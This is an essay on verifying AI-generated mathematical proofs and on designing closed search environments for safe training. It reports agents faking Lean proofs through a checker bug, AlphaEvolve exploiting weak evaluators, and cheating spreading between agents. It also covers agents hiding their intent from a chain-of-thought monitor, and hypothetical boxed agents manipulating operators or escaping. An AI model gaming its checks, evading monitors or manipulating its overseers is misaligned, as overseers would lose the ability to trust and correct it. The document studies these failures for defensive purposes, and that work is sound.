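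Calling this cheating would be unfair, since OpenAI asked for C and its agents proved it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, reports that OpenAI took the formal statement from that collection and changed only technical details such as notation. The kernel correctly accepted the proof. But for 26 years few people had considered that the equations might blow up only with an external force, so few had noticed how much the choice between the official options mattered.

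The version without a force may soon be settled. On November 20 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on it, written with the help of AI. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that they had not yet released the numerical calculation the proof depends on, so nobody else could check it.

### Open problems written down wrongly

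People can also make mistakes when they translate a statement into Lean. An AI system called Aristotle proved the Lean version of problem 124, one of hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures*, whose collection supplied the statement, gives a milder account, in which the statement mistakenly included an extra condition that Aristotle's proof did not use. Both accounts could be right, because a statement can be weaker than intended in more than one way.

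Very small slips can change a problem. In the Lean version of Erdős's problem 480, someone had written that m, instead of n, must not be zero. Another kind of mistake is a condition that nothing can satisfy. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number larger than 2 is divisible by 100, because there are no such primes and so no counterexamples.

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 such errors in a collection that now has 7,559 statements. Experts in Lean and in the relevant mathematics review each new statement, and contributors add simple test statements whose answers they already know. If a definition gives the wrong answer on one of these tests, it contains an error. AI systems also regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and people who inspect the results find that most come from mistakes in the wording. A surprisingly easy proof of a famous problem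 is therefore a reason to check whether the problem was stated correctly.

AI review alone may not be enough. *AI4SLT* (2026), about a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of checking by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and suggested larger and larger changes to the code, until a person constructed counterexamples. The kernel could not accept a proof of these statements, because false statements have no proof, but it would accept a valid proof of a true statement that differs from the intended one. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it, which is a much smaller task than approving the steps of the proof.

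### A certificate for a different argument

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in two forms, a paper for people to read and a Lean version for computers to check. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two do not match.

Bastounis and colleagues start with an easier example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0 the original expression is 1, but the faulty version gives −1. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

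In the Navier–Stokes case, they compared two passages in detail. One estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five, so it proves less. For another estimate, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument.

An AI system that translates a paper's proof into Lean keeps revising its attempt until Lean's kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the Lean proof establishes the theorem, not whether it follows the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, no faithful translation can pass, so the system has to prove the theorem another way.

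Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen considers the problem unlikely to be fatal, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is as secure as before, but a mathematician who builds on an intermediate result from the paper is relying on something that Lean has not checked and that few people have checked so far.

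### Bugs and the use of several kernels

Google DeepMind came across a faulty checker while studying how AI agents collaborate. It gave 100 agents 71 conjectures to prove in Lean. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to cheat, and that 27 minutes later no problems were left. According to tbreak, the agent had found a hole in a lightweight proof checker, and fake solutions spread through a library that the agents shared. Other agents examined the fakes, warned the rest and filed complaints, without any person telling them about the cheating.

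Lean itself has also had bugs, as Hindustan Times notes, so people ran several kernels on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If two kernels each wrongly accept one in a thousand faulty proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one faulty proof in a million.

However, two kernels may have the same bug if their programmers misread the same rule of Lean in the same way. Different programming languages and authors make this less likely but do not rule it out.

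A second kernel is most useful if the AI system has never had access to it. A system that submits millions of attempts to one kernel may find a bug in it by chance and learn to exploit it. A faulty proof that relies on that bug would be unlikely to pass a kernel the system has never tried.

For the same reason, a kernel is a better check on an AI system's proof than another AI model. A kernel is a conventional program that applies fixed rules literally, so it is unlikely to accept the same bad argument that the AI system did. Two language models trained on similar texts might well miss the same error.

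### AlphaEvolve and weak evaluators

A checker can work exactly as designed and still test too little. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites programs to raise their scores. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. They observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions.

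Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes because it is zero at 0.1 and 0.2 and positive at the other test points, but it is −0.0025 at 0.15. If a small dip like this improves the score, a search that tries thousands of programs will tend to find it.

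Testing more points makes the possible dips smaller but does not eliminate them. A better solution is to require the function to be above zero by some margin at every test point. If the function's slope is never steeper than L and the test points are a distance h apart, then no point is further than h/2 from a test point, and the function can drop by at most L × h/2 over that distance. So if the function is at least L × h/2 at every test point, it can't be negative anywhere. In the example, L is 1.7 and h is 0.1, so the function would need to be at least 0.085 at each test point. It is zero at two of them, so the stricter evaluator would reject it.

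AlphaEvolve could also exploit the mistakes of cheap language models when a problem's set-up relied on their answers. In other cases the search tended toward trivial solutions that scored well, and the researchers had to design an evaluator that didn't reward them. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of evaluator strongly affects the quality of the results, and that evaluators need careful design to withstand this kind of search.

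Making an evaluator more helpful to a search can also make it less strict. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. AlphaEvolve made faster progress with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the obvious score, the number of touching pairs, because the distance score rewarded near misses. Cylinders that nearly touch do not solve the problem, so a laboratory can use the forgiving score to guide the search and a strict one to decide what to accept.

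The researchers did something similar for Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. They wanted a method for building small Kakeya sets on grids whose sides have a prime number of points, and it had to work for infinitely many primes. AlphaEvolve's evaluator tested each method on many large primes, which rewarded general methods but could not cover every prime. So for promising methods, the researchers asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for a formula for the size of the sets and a proof. They then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.

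In three dimensions, the researchers also had AlphaProof translate one of these proofs into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, so they checked the argument by hand. A score on selected primes had guided the search well in both cases, but they did not treat it as proof.

### When genuine discoveries are rare

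A checker that seems very accurate can still accept mostly wrong results if genuine discoveries are rare enough. Suppose one candidate in a million is genuine, and the checker accepts every genuine candidate but also accepts one in every 100,000 wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, it will accept the one genuine discovery and about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted results are genuine.

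In general, if a share p of the candidates is genuine and the checker wrongly accepts a share f of the others, the genuine share of accepted results is

p / (p + f × (1 − p)).

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| Wrong candidates accepted | Wrong results per genuine one | Genuine share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 91% |
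| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

The error rate has to be ten times lower for half the accepted results to be genuine, and about a thousand times lower for 99% to be genuine. A laboratory would also struggle to show that its checker is that good. To be 95% sure that it accepts fewer than one in 100 million wrong candidates, the laboratory would have to test about 300 million wrong candidates and find that none were accepted.

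A 9% share may be acceptable if an expert reviews whatever passes, because the expert does only 11 reviews for every genuine discovery. It becomes a problem when people treat acceptance as final, or when each review takes months.

In practice, genuine results can be a small minority of candidates. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to go through 700 Erdős problems listed as open in a database. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that of 200 candidate solutions graded correct or incorrect, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". It treats this low share as a reason to require a complete Lean proof.

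#### How training makes the errors more common

The calculation assumes that the checker's errors don't influence which candidates the system produces. That assumption no longer holds once the system is trained against the checker. At the start, ten wrong results pass for every genuine one, and training reinforces both kinds. The wrong ones are also likely to be easier to repeat, because a trick that exploits a flaw in the checker may work on the next thousand problems too, while a discovery that solves one problem often does not solve the next.

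Suppose training makes genuine discoveries a hundred times as common, at 100 per million candidates, and the trick a thousand times as common, at 10,000 per million. The laboratory gets far more discoveries than before, but only about 1% of the accepted results are genuine. The checker now accepts about one in 100 wrong candidates, although its code has not changed. An error rate measured on random candidates before training would be far too low.

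A second checker that played no part in training can catch many of the tricks that pass the first. If it misses only one in a thousand, ten of the 10,000 tricks get through along with the 100 genuine discoveries, so about 91% of what passes is genuine. If the laboratory also uses the second checker's verdicts in training, the system can learn that checker's mistakes too.

In AlphaEvolve, a program that exploits the evaluator gets a high score and becomes an example for later attempts, so a system can learn to exploit its evaluator without training in the usual sense. The danger is much smaller for a proof in Lean, because there is no known collection of false proofs that Lean's kernel accepts, and people can fix a kernel bug when they find one.

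### What agents learn from an accepted cheat

An agent that cheats on one check might go on to misbehave elsewhere. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites 2025 work from Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, along with other studies, as evidence that reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. If so, a weak check may not only give a laboratory a few false results but also lead the agent to misbehave in work unrelated to the check.

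Punishing cheating can make it harder to see. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Vaid describes, a monitor could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading agents' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's judgment part of the training reward and trained the agents heavily, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to.

Vaid's own experiments, which involve no training, test how agents react when they see that someone else's cheat has passed. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. Vaid ran 17 experiments, using 20,111 agents based on six commercial models.

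Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. In teams, they shared a record of everyone's earlier work, with labels showing whether the tests had accepted each piece. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of the agents in teams broke the rule. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that did not read it. Describing the result check apparently led many agents to treat the rule as optional.

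Catching cheats did not fully prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record where other agents could see them, and 59 of 172 agents cheated. With a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied accepted cheats. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. It also shows them a method that works, whereas every honest attempt has failed. Agents copied rejected cheats too, which suggests that permission can't be the only reason.

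Cheating carried over to a new problem, but only within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

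Warnings from honest colleagues worked better than rejections. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. But when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the percentages may be quite different in other kinds of research.

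These findings matter for large searches because the agents usually share their work. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent each other 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI passed useful ideas between groups. Sharing spreads good ideas quickly, but it would spread a way around the check just as well. In that search, a false proof would still have had to pass Lean's check at the end. If a team relies on a weaker test, one agent's trick may spread to all the others before anyone looks at the results.

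### Correct results that are harmful or unreadable

Better checkers would not help if a correct result is itself dangerous, as with the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. A more reliable checker would make a criminal more certain that an attack using such a weakness works.

People may also learn little from a correct result. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* includes interviews with mathematicians who believed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof because the Lean code had passed, but who got little out of the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, one of the researchers who tested AlphaEvolve, said it was "not written for humans". The paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine,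 or how the ideas fit together. He thought it could still advance the field after serious rewriting.

Not everyone finds this alarming. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Kevin Buzzard points out that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. Readers of those papers can at least ask someone about each part, but an AI-generated proof may have parts that no person has ever understood.

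Readers could also once judge a proof partly by its style. Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians tended to be bad writers who emphasised the wrong things, but that style is no longer a reliable signal because AI's arguments look convincing whether or not they are right. He thinks requiring AI systems to write in a formally verified language would in principle solve most of this problem. That would prevent wrong proofs from being accepted, but it wouldn't ensure that a correct proof teaches people anything.

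An unreadable proof is worth even less without a certificate. In October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, but did not publish it. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. They have to check it by reading it, which a Lean version would have saved them from doing.

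Someone who has to approve the use of a result needs to know more than whether it is true. In the matrix example, a proof might show that a program always returns the right product without ruling out that it also copies the tables to an outside server. A person who can read the program may notice the copying, but one who can't has to think of the danger in advance and ask for a proof that it does not happen.

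Approvers also need to know where a result applies. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft. The certified theorem shows that these equations can break down, but not whether that could ever happen in the air around a wing. Mathematicians could reassure the engineers only after understanding how the proof works and finding that it needs a force so contrived that nothing like it occurs in nature.

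## Searching in a closed environment and approving what leaves it

Checking results makes it possible to judge work that nobody understands, while approving each step keeps training from rewarding hidden effects on the world. A laboratory can get much of both benefits by running the search in a closed computing environment, where the search can affect the outside world only through the result it submits. The agent can try anything inside. A checker scores the result before anyone uses it, and people then decide what to do with it.

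Holden Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, in which the agent does its unseen thinking in isolation, already contains most of this idea. As Byrnes describes it, the key requirement is that the training signal never depends on the consequences of the agent's actions in the world. If the agent helps the project by sending an email that manipulates its recipient, training does not reinforce the manipulation, because trainers score only how good the email looked before the agent sent it.

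If the proposal is a finished proof or program, a checker can approve or reject it in place of an overseer, as long as this happens before the result affects anything outside the closed environment.

### Counting a whole search as one step

An AlphaProof search has many steps under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, because Lean responds to every tactic. Treating the whole search as one step is a decision about where to cut off the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can run within the search, but the reward may not depend on anything that happens after the result leaves.

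A causal diagram shows what this achieves. Let e be the state of the closed environment, x the submitted result, c the checker's verdict, h the human decision about using the result, and w what happens in the world afterwards. The arrows are

search → e → x → c and x → h → w.

Only c is a reward. The agent can have an incentive to control e, x and c, but not h or w, because no arrows lead from either to c. This applies the theorem behind MONA to one very large step, with the check as the immediate reward. If trainers also reward the agent when people approve its result, it gains by making results look harmless. A laboratory can avoid this by using approval only to decide what leaves the closed environment, not to train the agent.

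The diagram is accurate only if the search meets five conditions.

#### People fix the specification before the search

An agent that helps write the specification can make its own task easier. In the MONA programming task, for example, agents did this by writing trivial tests. The agent may still invent practice problems, as long as only a proof of the original statement counts as success. If people want to change the specification after seeing a result, they should start a new search.

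#### The agent cannot alter the checker

If the checker runs where the agent works, the agent can raise its score by changing the checker instead of improving the result. The laboratory can prevent this by putting the checker on a separate machine that accepts a submission and returns a verdict. A long search may still find errors already in the checker. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in mathematical software to manipulate its user.

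#### Nothing leaves except the result

Without this condition, even a perfect checker can reward a break-in, as in the stolen password example. Like the internet, shared disks, job queues and progress reports to staff are ways out of the environment. Information, such as a stored copy of the web, can still be brought in before the search starts.

#### The result does nothing until someone approves it

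A program that assigns jobs in a data centre could disrupt real services if it went live as soon as it passed its test. The agent's reward also has to be final before anyone uses the program, because if it depended on how well the program ran in the data centre, the agent could gain by influencing the engineers or the other programs there.

People also need a safe way to inspect the result, because some files run code when opened and a long written explanation can persuade its reader.

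#### No reward carries over from one search to the next

Suppose one search produces a useful software library with a hidden flaw, and a later search uses that flaw to fool its checker. If the later score also rewards the earlier search, training encourages the agent to plant such flaws. Rewarding each search only for its own score removes that incentive. A later search could still find a flaw by accident, so clearing out old files between searches helps.

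### A boxed agent with a safety theorem

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, proved a safety result for a similar arrangement. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets no reward for the remaining time.

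BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. Its words cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all its rewards for that episode, so gaining power outside does not help it. It still has to learn this, because it starts with many possible models of the world and plans with the one that seems most probable.

The proof that BoMAI becomes capable assumes that the possibilities it considers include the true model of the world and the true behaviour of a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. Under these assumptions, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and it asks for the mentor's help less and less.

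BoMAI gives less initial weight to models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. The safety proof also assumes that an accurate model in which the agent can raise its reward through the outside world always needs more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues show that a harsh enough penalty on memory then makes it as likely as desired that BoMAI eventually stops using such models for good.

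This penalty deals with a gap in the simple argument for the sealed room. The computer stores each reward as a number that someone could change later. BoMAI might learn a model in which its reward is that stored number, and try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that alters it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience cannot rule out this model. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself guarantee a well-behaved agent. A laboratory that runs closed searches should therefore also protect the recorded scores after the search ends, including from its own staff.

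The evidence for the memory assumption is thin, and Cohen and colleagues call it preliminary. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they found the smallest neural network that performed above the median. For tasks whose state consists of two to four numbers, these networks had layers 8 to 24 units wide. For two tasks with 24 numbers, the widths were 400 and 1,600. This suggests that larger environments take more memory to model, which is only loosely related to the assumption.

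BoMAI also needs far too much computation to run. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call it "wildly intractable". They offer only informal arguments about the period before the agent becomes safe. They expect it to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

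#### Objections to the boxed agent

In an online discussion of the proposal, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano objected that BoMAI would give answers that look good to a person instead of answers that are good. Wei Dai added that it would manipulate the operator's mind to maximize its reward if it could. In one of Dai's examples, the operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is yes, BoMAI would say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and end its rewards.

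Cohen accepted that BoMAI can only do tasks that the operator can score without leaving the room, but he pointed out that a task that can be checked automatically needs no operator. This answers Dai's objection for a proof search, since BoMAI cannot persuade a Lean kernel. It also removes the risk, which Cohen and colleagues discuss, that BoMAI could threaten the operator with harm outside the room.

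Christiano also thought that proving safety in the long run is easier than it sounds if one assumes that nothing irreversible goes wrong first. A laboratory cannot assume that, so it needs a closed environment that works from the first day, whatever the agent believes about it.

### Question-answering systems

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, studied Oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. They deliberately assumed the worst about the Oracle's abilities. In their setup, the box around the Oracle is perfect, but at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary Oracle would therefore give that answer, so they proposed two designs that would not.

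A counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer goes to an automated system, which scores it against what later happens in the world. In all other cases, the Oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer. The Oracle therefore gains nothing from a manipulative answer, as long as the answer cannot manipulate the automated system.

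Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design by having the Oracle predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the Oracle publicly predicted 6. The Oracle learned to predict profits accurately when nobody saw its answer, but its published predictions stayed inaccurate.

A proof avoids this problem because it is equally valid whether or not anyone reads it. A kernel can also check it immediately, so a laboratory can score every proof before anyone reads it. The counterfactual Oracle learns only from hidden answers. If 1% of its answers were hidden, it would learn nothing from the other 99%.

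The low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. But a combination of safe answers can be dangerous. Suppose all 32 possible five-bit messages are safe. Two Oracles that each send one can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous. If neither Oracle gets its reward until both have answered, they can gain by producing a dangerous combination together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next.

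A proof with millions of lines could contain many hidden messages. But if people fixed the theorem in advance, the laboratory can release only a single yes or no on whether the kernel accepted the proof. Mathematicians could then use the theorem while the proof stayed inside, although outsiders would have to trust the laboratory's check. Letting people read the proof would be a separate decision.

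### How large a step can safely be

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They warn that this could severely limit strongly superhuman agents, and that nobody knows how severely. A search lasting weeks may still fit this advice, because the harm a step can do depends more on what it can affect than on how long it takes. An agent can do more damage with one email than with a month of failed Lean tactics, if those tactics cannot affect anything outside the search.

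The advice still matters if the environment might leak. Byrnes considers it far-fetched that an agent that isn't trying to escape would get out a little by accident and learn from the reward to do it more, and he thinks ordinary computer security could prevent this. But he expects an agent that is trying to escape to be very hard to contain. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a similar 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolation offers little safety if an Oracle's aims conflict with those of its users. A closed environment is therefore better at keeping training from rewarding harmful behaviour than at containing an agent that already has harmful aims.

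#### Training an agent to plan

Byrnes worries that long periods of unseen thinking could produce such an agent. An agent that thinks for hours does better if it can plan ahead, set subgoals, invent strategies and notice what it is confused about. It would need the same abilities to carry out a harmful plan. Byrnes also expects it to develop preferences about the future, because predicting the future helps it predict what auditors will approve. It might then pass every audit until, in an unfamiliar situation, acting on those preferences conflicted with what the auditors wanted.

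Karnofsky thinks this could happen but is noticeably less likely than trouble from training that directly rewards unintended outcomes. An automatic check also removes one of Byrnes's reasons for concern, because the agent no longer has to predict an auditor's opinion. But hard proofs still require planning. Byrnes would worry less if each period of thinking were very short, although he doubts such an agent could accomplish much.

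A laboratory can reduce this risk by using a specialised system. AlphaProof, for example, has to choose proof tactics well, which doesn't require information about people. A general-purpose model already contains a lot of that information, and its developer may later give it internet access and other work. Closed searches could also make it better at planning in that work. The five conditions do not cover this later use, so the developer would need to test the model again before giving it wider access.

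#### Reward hacking inside the search

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a step, and if the whole search is one step, the AI can spend thousands of actions preparing a hack. Farquhar and colleagues' claim that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect does not apply to a search that lasts weeks.

The closed environment limits the damage when an agent fools the checker. The agent gets a reward for a false result, but the result has no effect until someone approves it. Before approving it, the laboratory can run a second checker that the search has never used. Approving everything that passes a weak test would remove this protection.

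### Applying the conditions to a proof search

A proof search can meet all five conditions. People write the theorem in Lean and review it, the agent works without a network connection, and a kernel on another machine checks an exported copy of the proof. The score is final before anyone sees the result, and each search starts in a clean environment. People can also decline to start a search if they think the proof could cause harm, for example by showing how to break an encryption method.

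It is less safe for the agent to work with a mathematician during the search, as Claude did with Levent Alpöge on the Riemann hypothesis, because its suggestions leave the environment before the final check. If trainers rewarded the agent for the finished proof, it could also gain by influencing its collaborator. A laboratory that wants both collaboration and the myopic guarantee could end the step at each message and base the reward on what the agent had done by then.

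The kernel does not check any explanation written for people, so the laboratory can release the proof first and have someone review the explanation before relying on it.

### A protein design campaign

The decisive check on a protein design is a laboratory test, so the design has to leave the closed environment first. A whole protein-design campaign therefore cannot count as one closed search, but each round of design can. People choose the target and the permitted kind of protein. The agent then produces, say, 90 designs, and a fixed prediction program scores them immediately. People decide which designs to order for testing, and the measurements come back weeks later.

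If trainers reward the agent for those measurements, it can increase its reward by getting its designs past the people who place the order, or by affecting how the laboratory tests them. Trainers can instead use the measurements to improve the prediction program, then freeze it again before the next round. The agent may also receive the measurements as information. Its earlier designs influence the updated program, but it gets no reward for that influence because each round's reward is separate.

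The drawback is that the agent learns from predictions instead of real tests, and may find designs that the prediction program wrongly predicts will work. The laboratory would notice because few of them would work. For small binding proteins of an approved kind, the main harm is likely to be wasted tests. For proteins that could be toxic, the people who approve the order need to examine the designs much more closely, since a wrong prediction could be dangerous.

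Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to judge choices whose value is hard to measure in isolation. If an Oracle recommends a research project, people can fund it along with a random project from the same list and compare the two. A protein laboratory could similarly order some designs made by a standard method to see whether the agent's designs are better.

### Machine-learning experiments on shared computers

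An agent that runs machine-learning experiments on a company's shared computers does not meet several of the conditions. Suppose its task is to find a training method that raises a small model's test score. It could take computing time from other people's jobs, copy the test answers from a shared disk or change evaluation code that other teams use. It could also leave behind a running program that helps its next experiment. Some of these actions produce a false score, while others produce a real improvement by harmful means.

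The company could close this search by giving the agent its own machines, a fixed computing budget and read-only copies of the data. It would test the trained models on a separate machine with questions the agent has never seen, then save the proposed method and erase everything else. This costs more than sharing, because some machines would stand idle between searches and later experiments could not reuse unapproved files. If the company cannot afford that, it can approve the actions that affect other users, such as starting large jobs or changing shared code, and reward each one without waiting for the final score.

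Approving the result is also harder than approving a proof. A trained model is a huge set of numbers that people cannot read, and its test score does not show how the model will behave outside the test. The company can instead ask for a short change to the training code, which engineers can read and test on a fresh model. They need to be especially careful if they plan to use the change to train the next research agent. No reward passes from one search to the next, but a flaw in the approved code could affect every agent they train with it.
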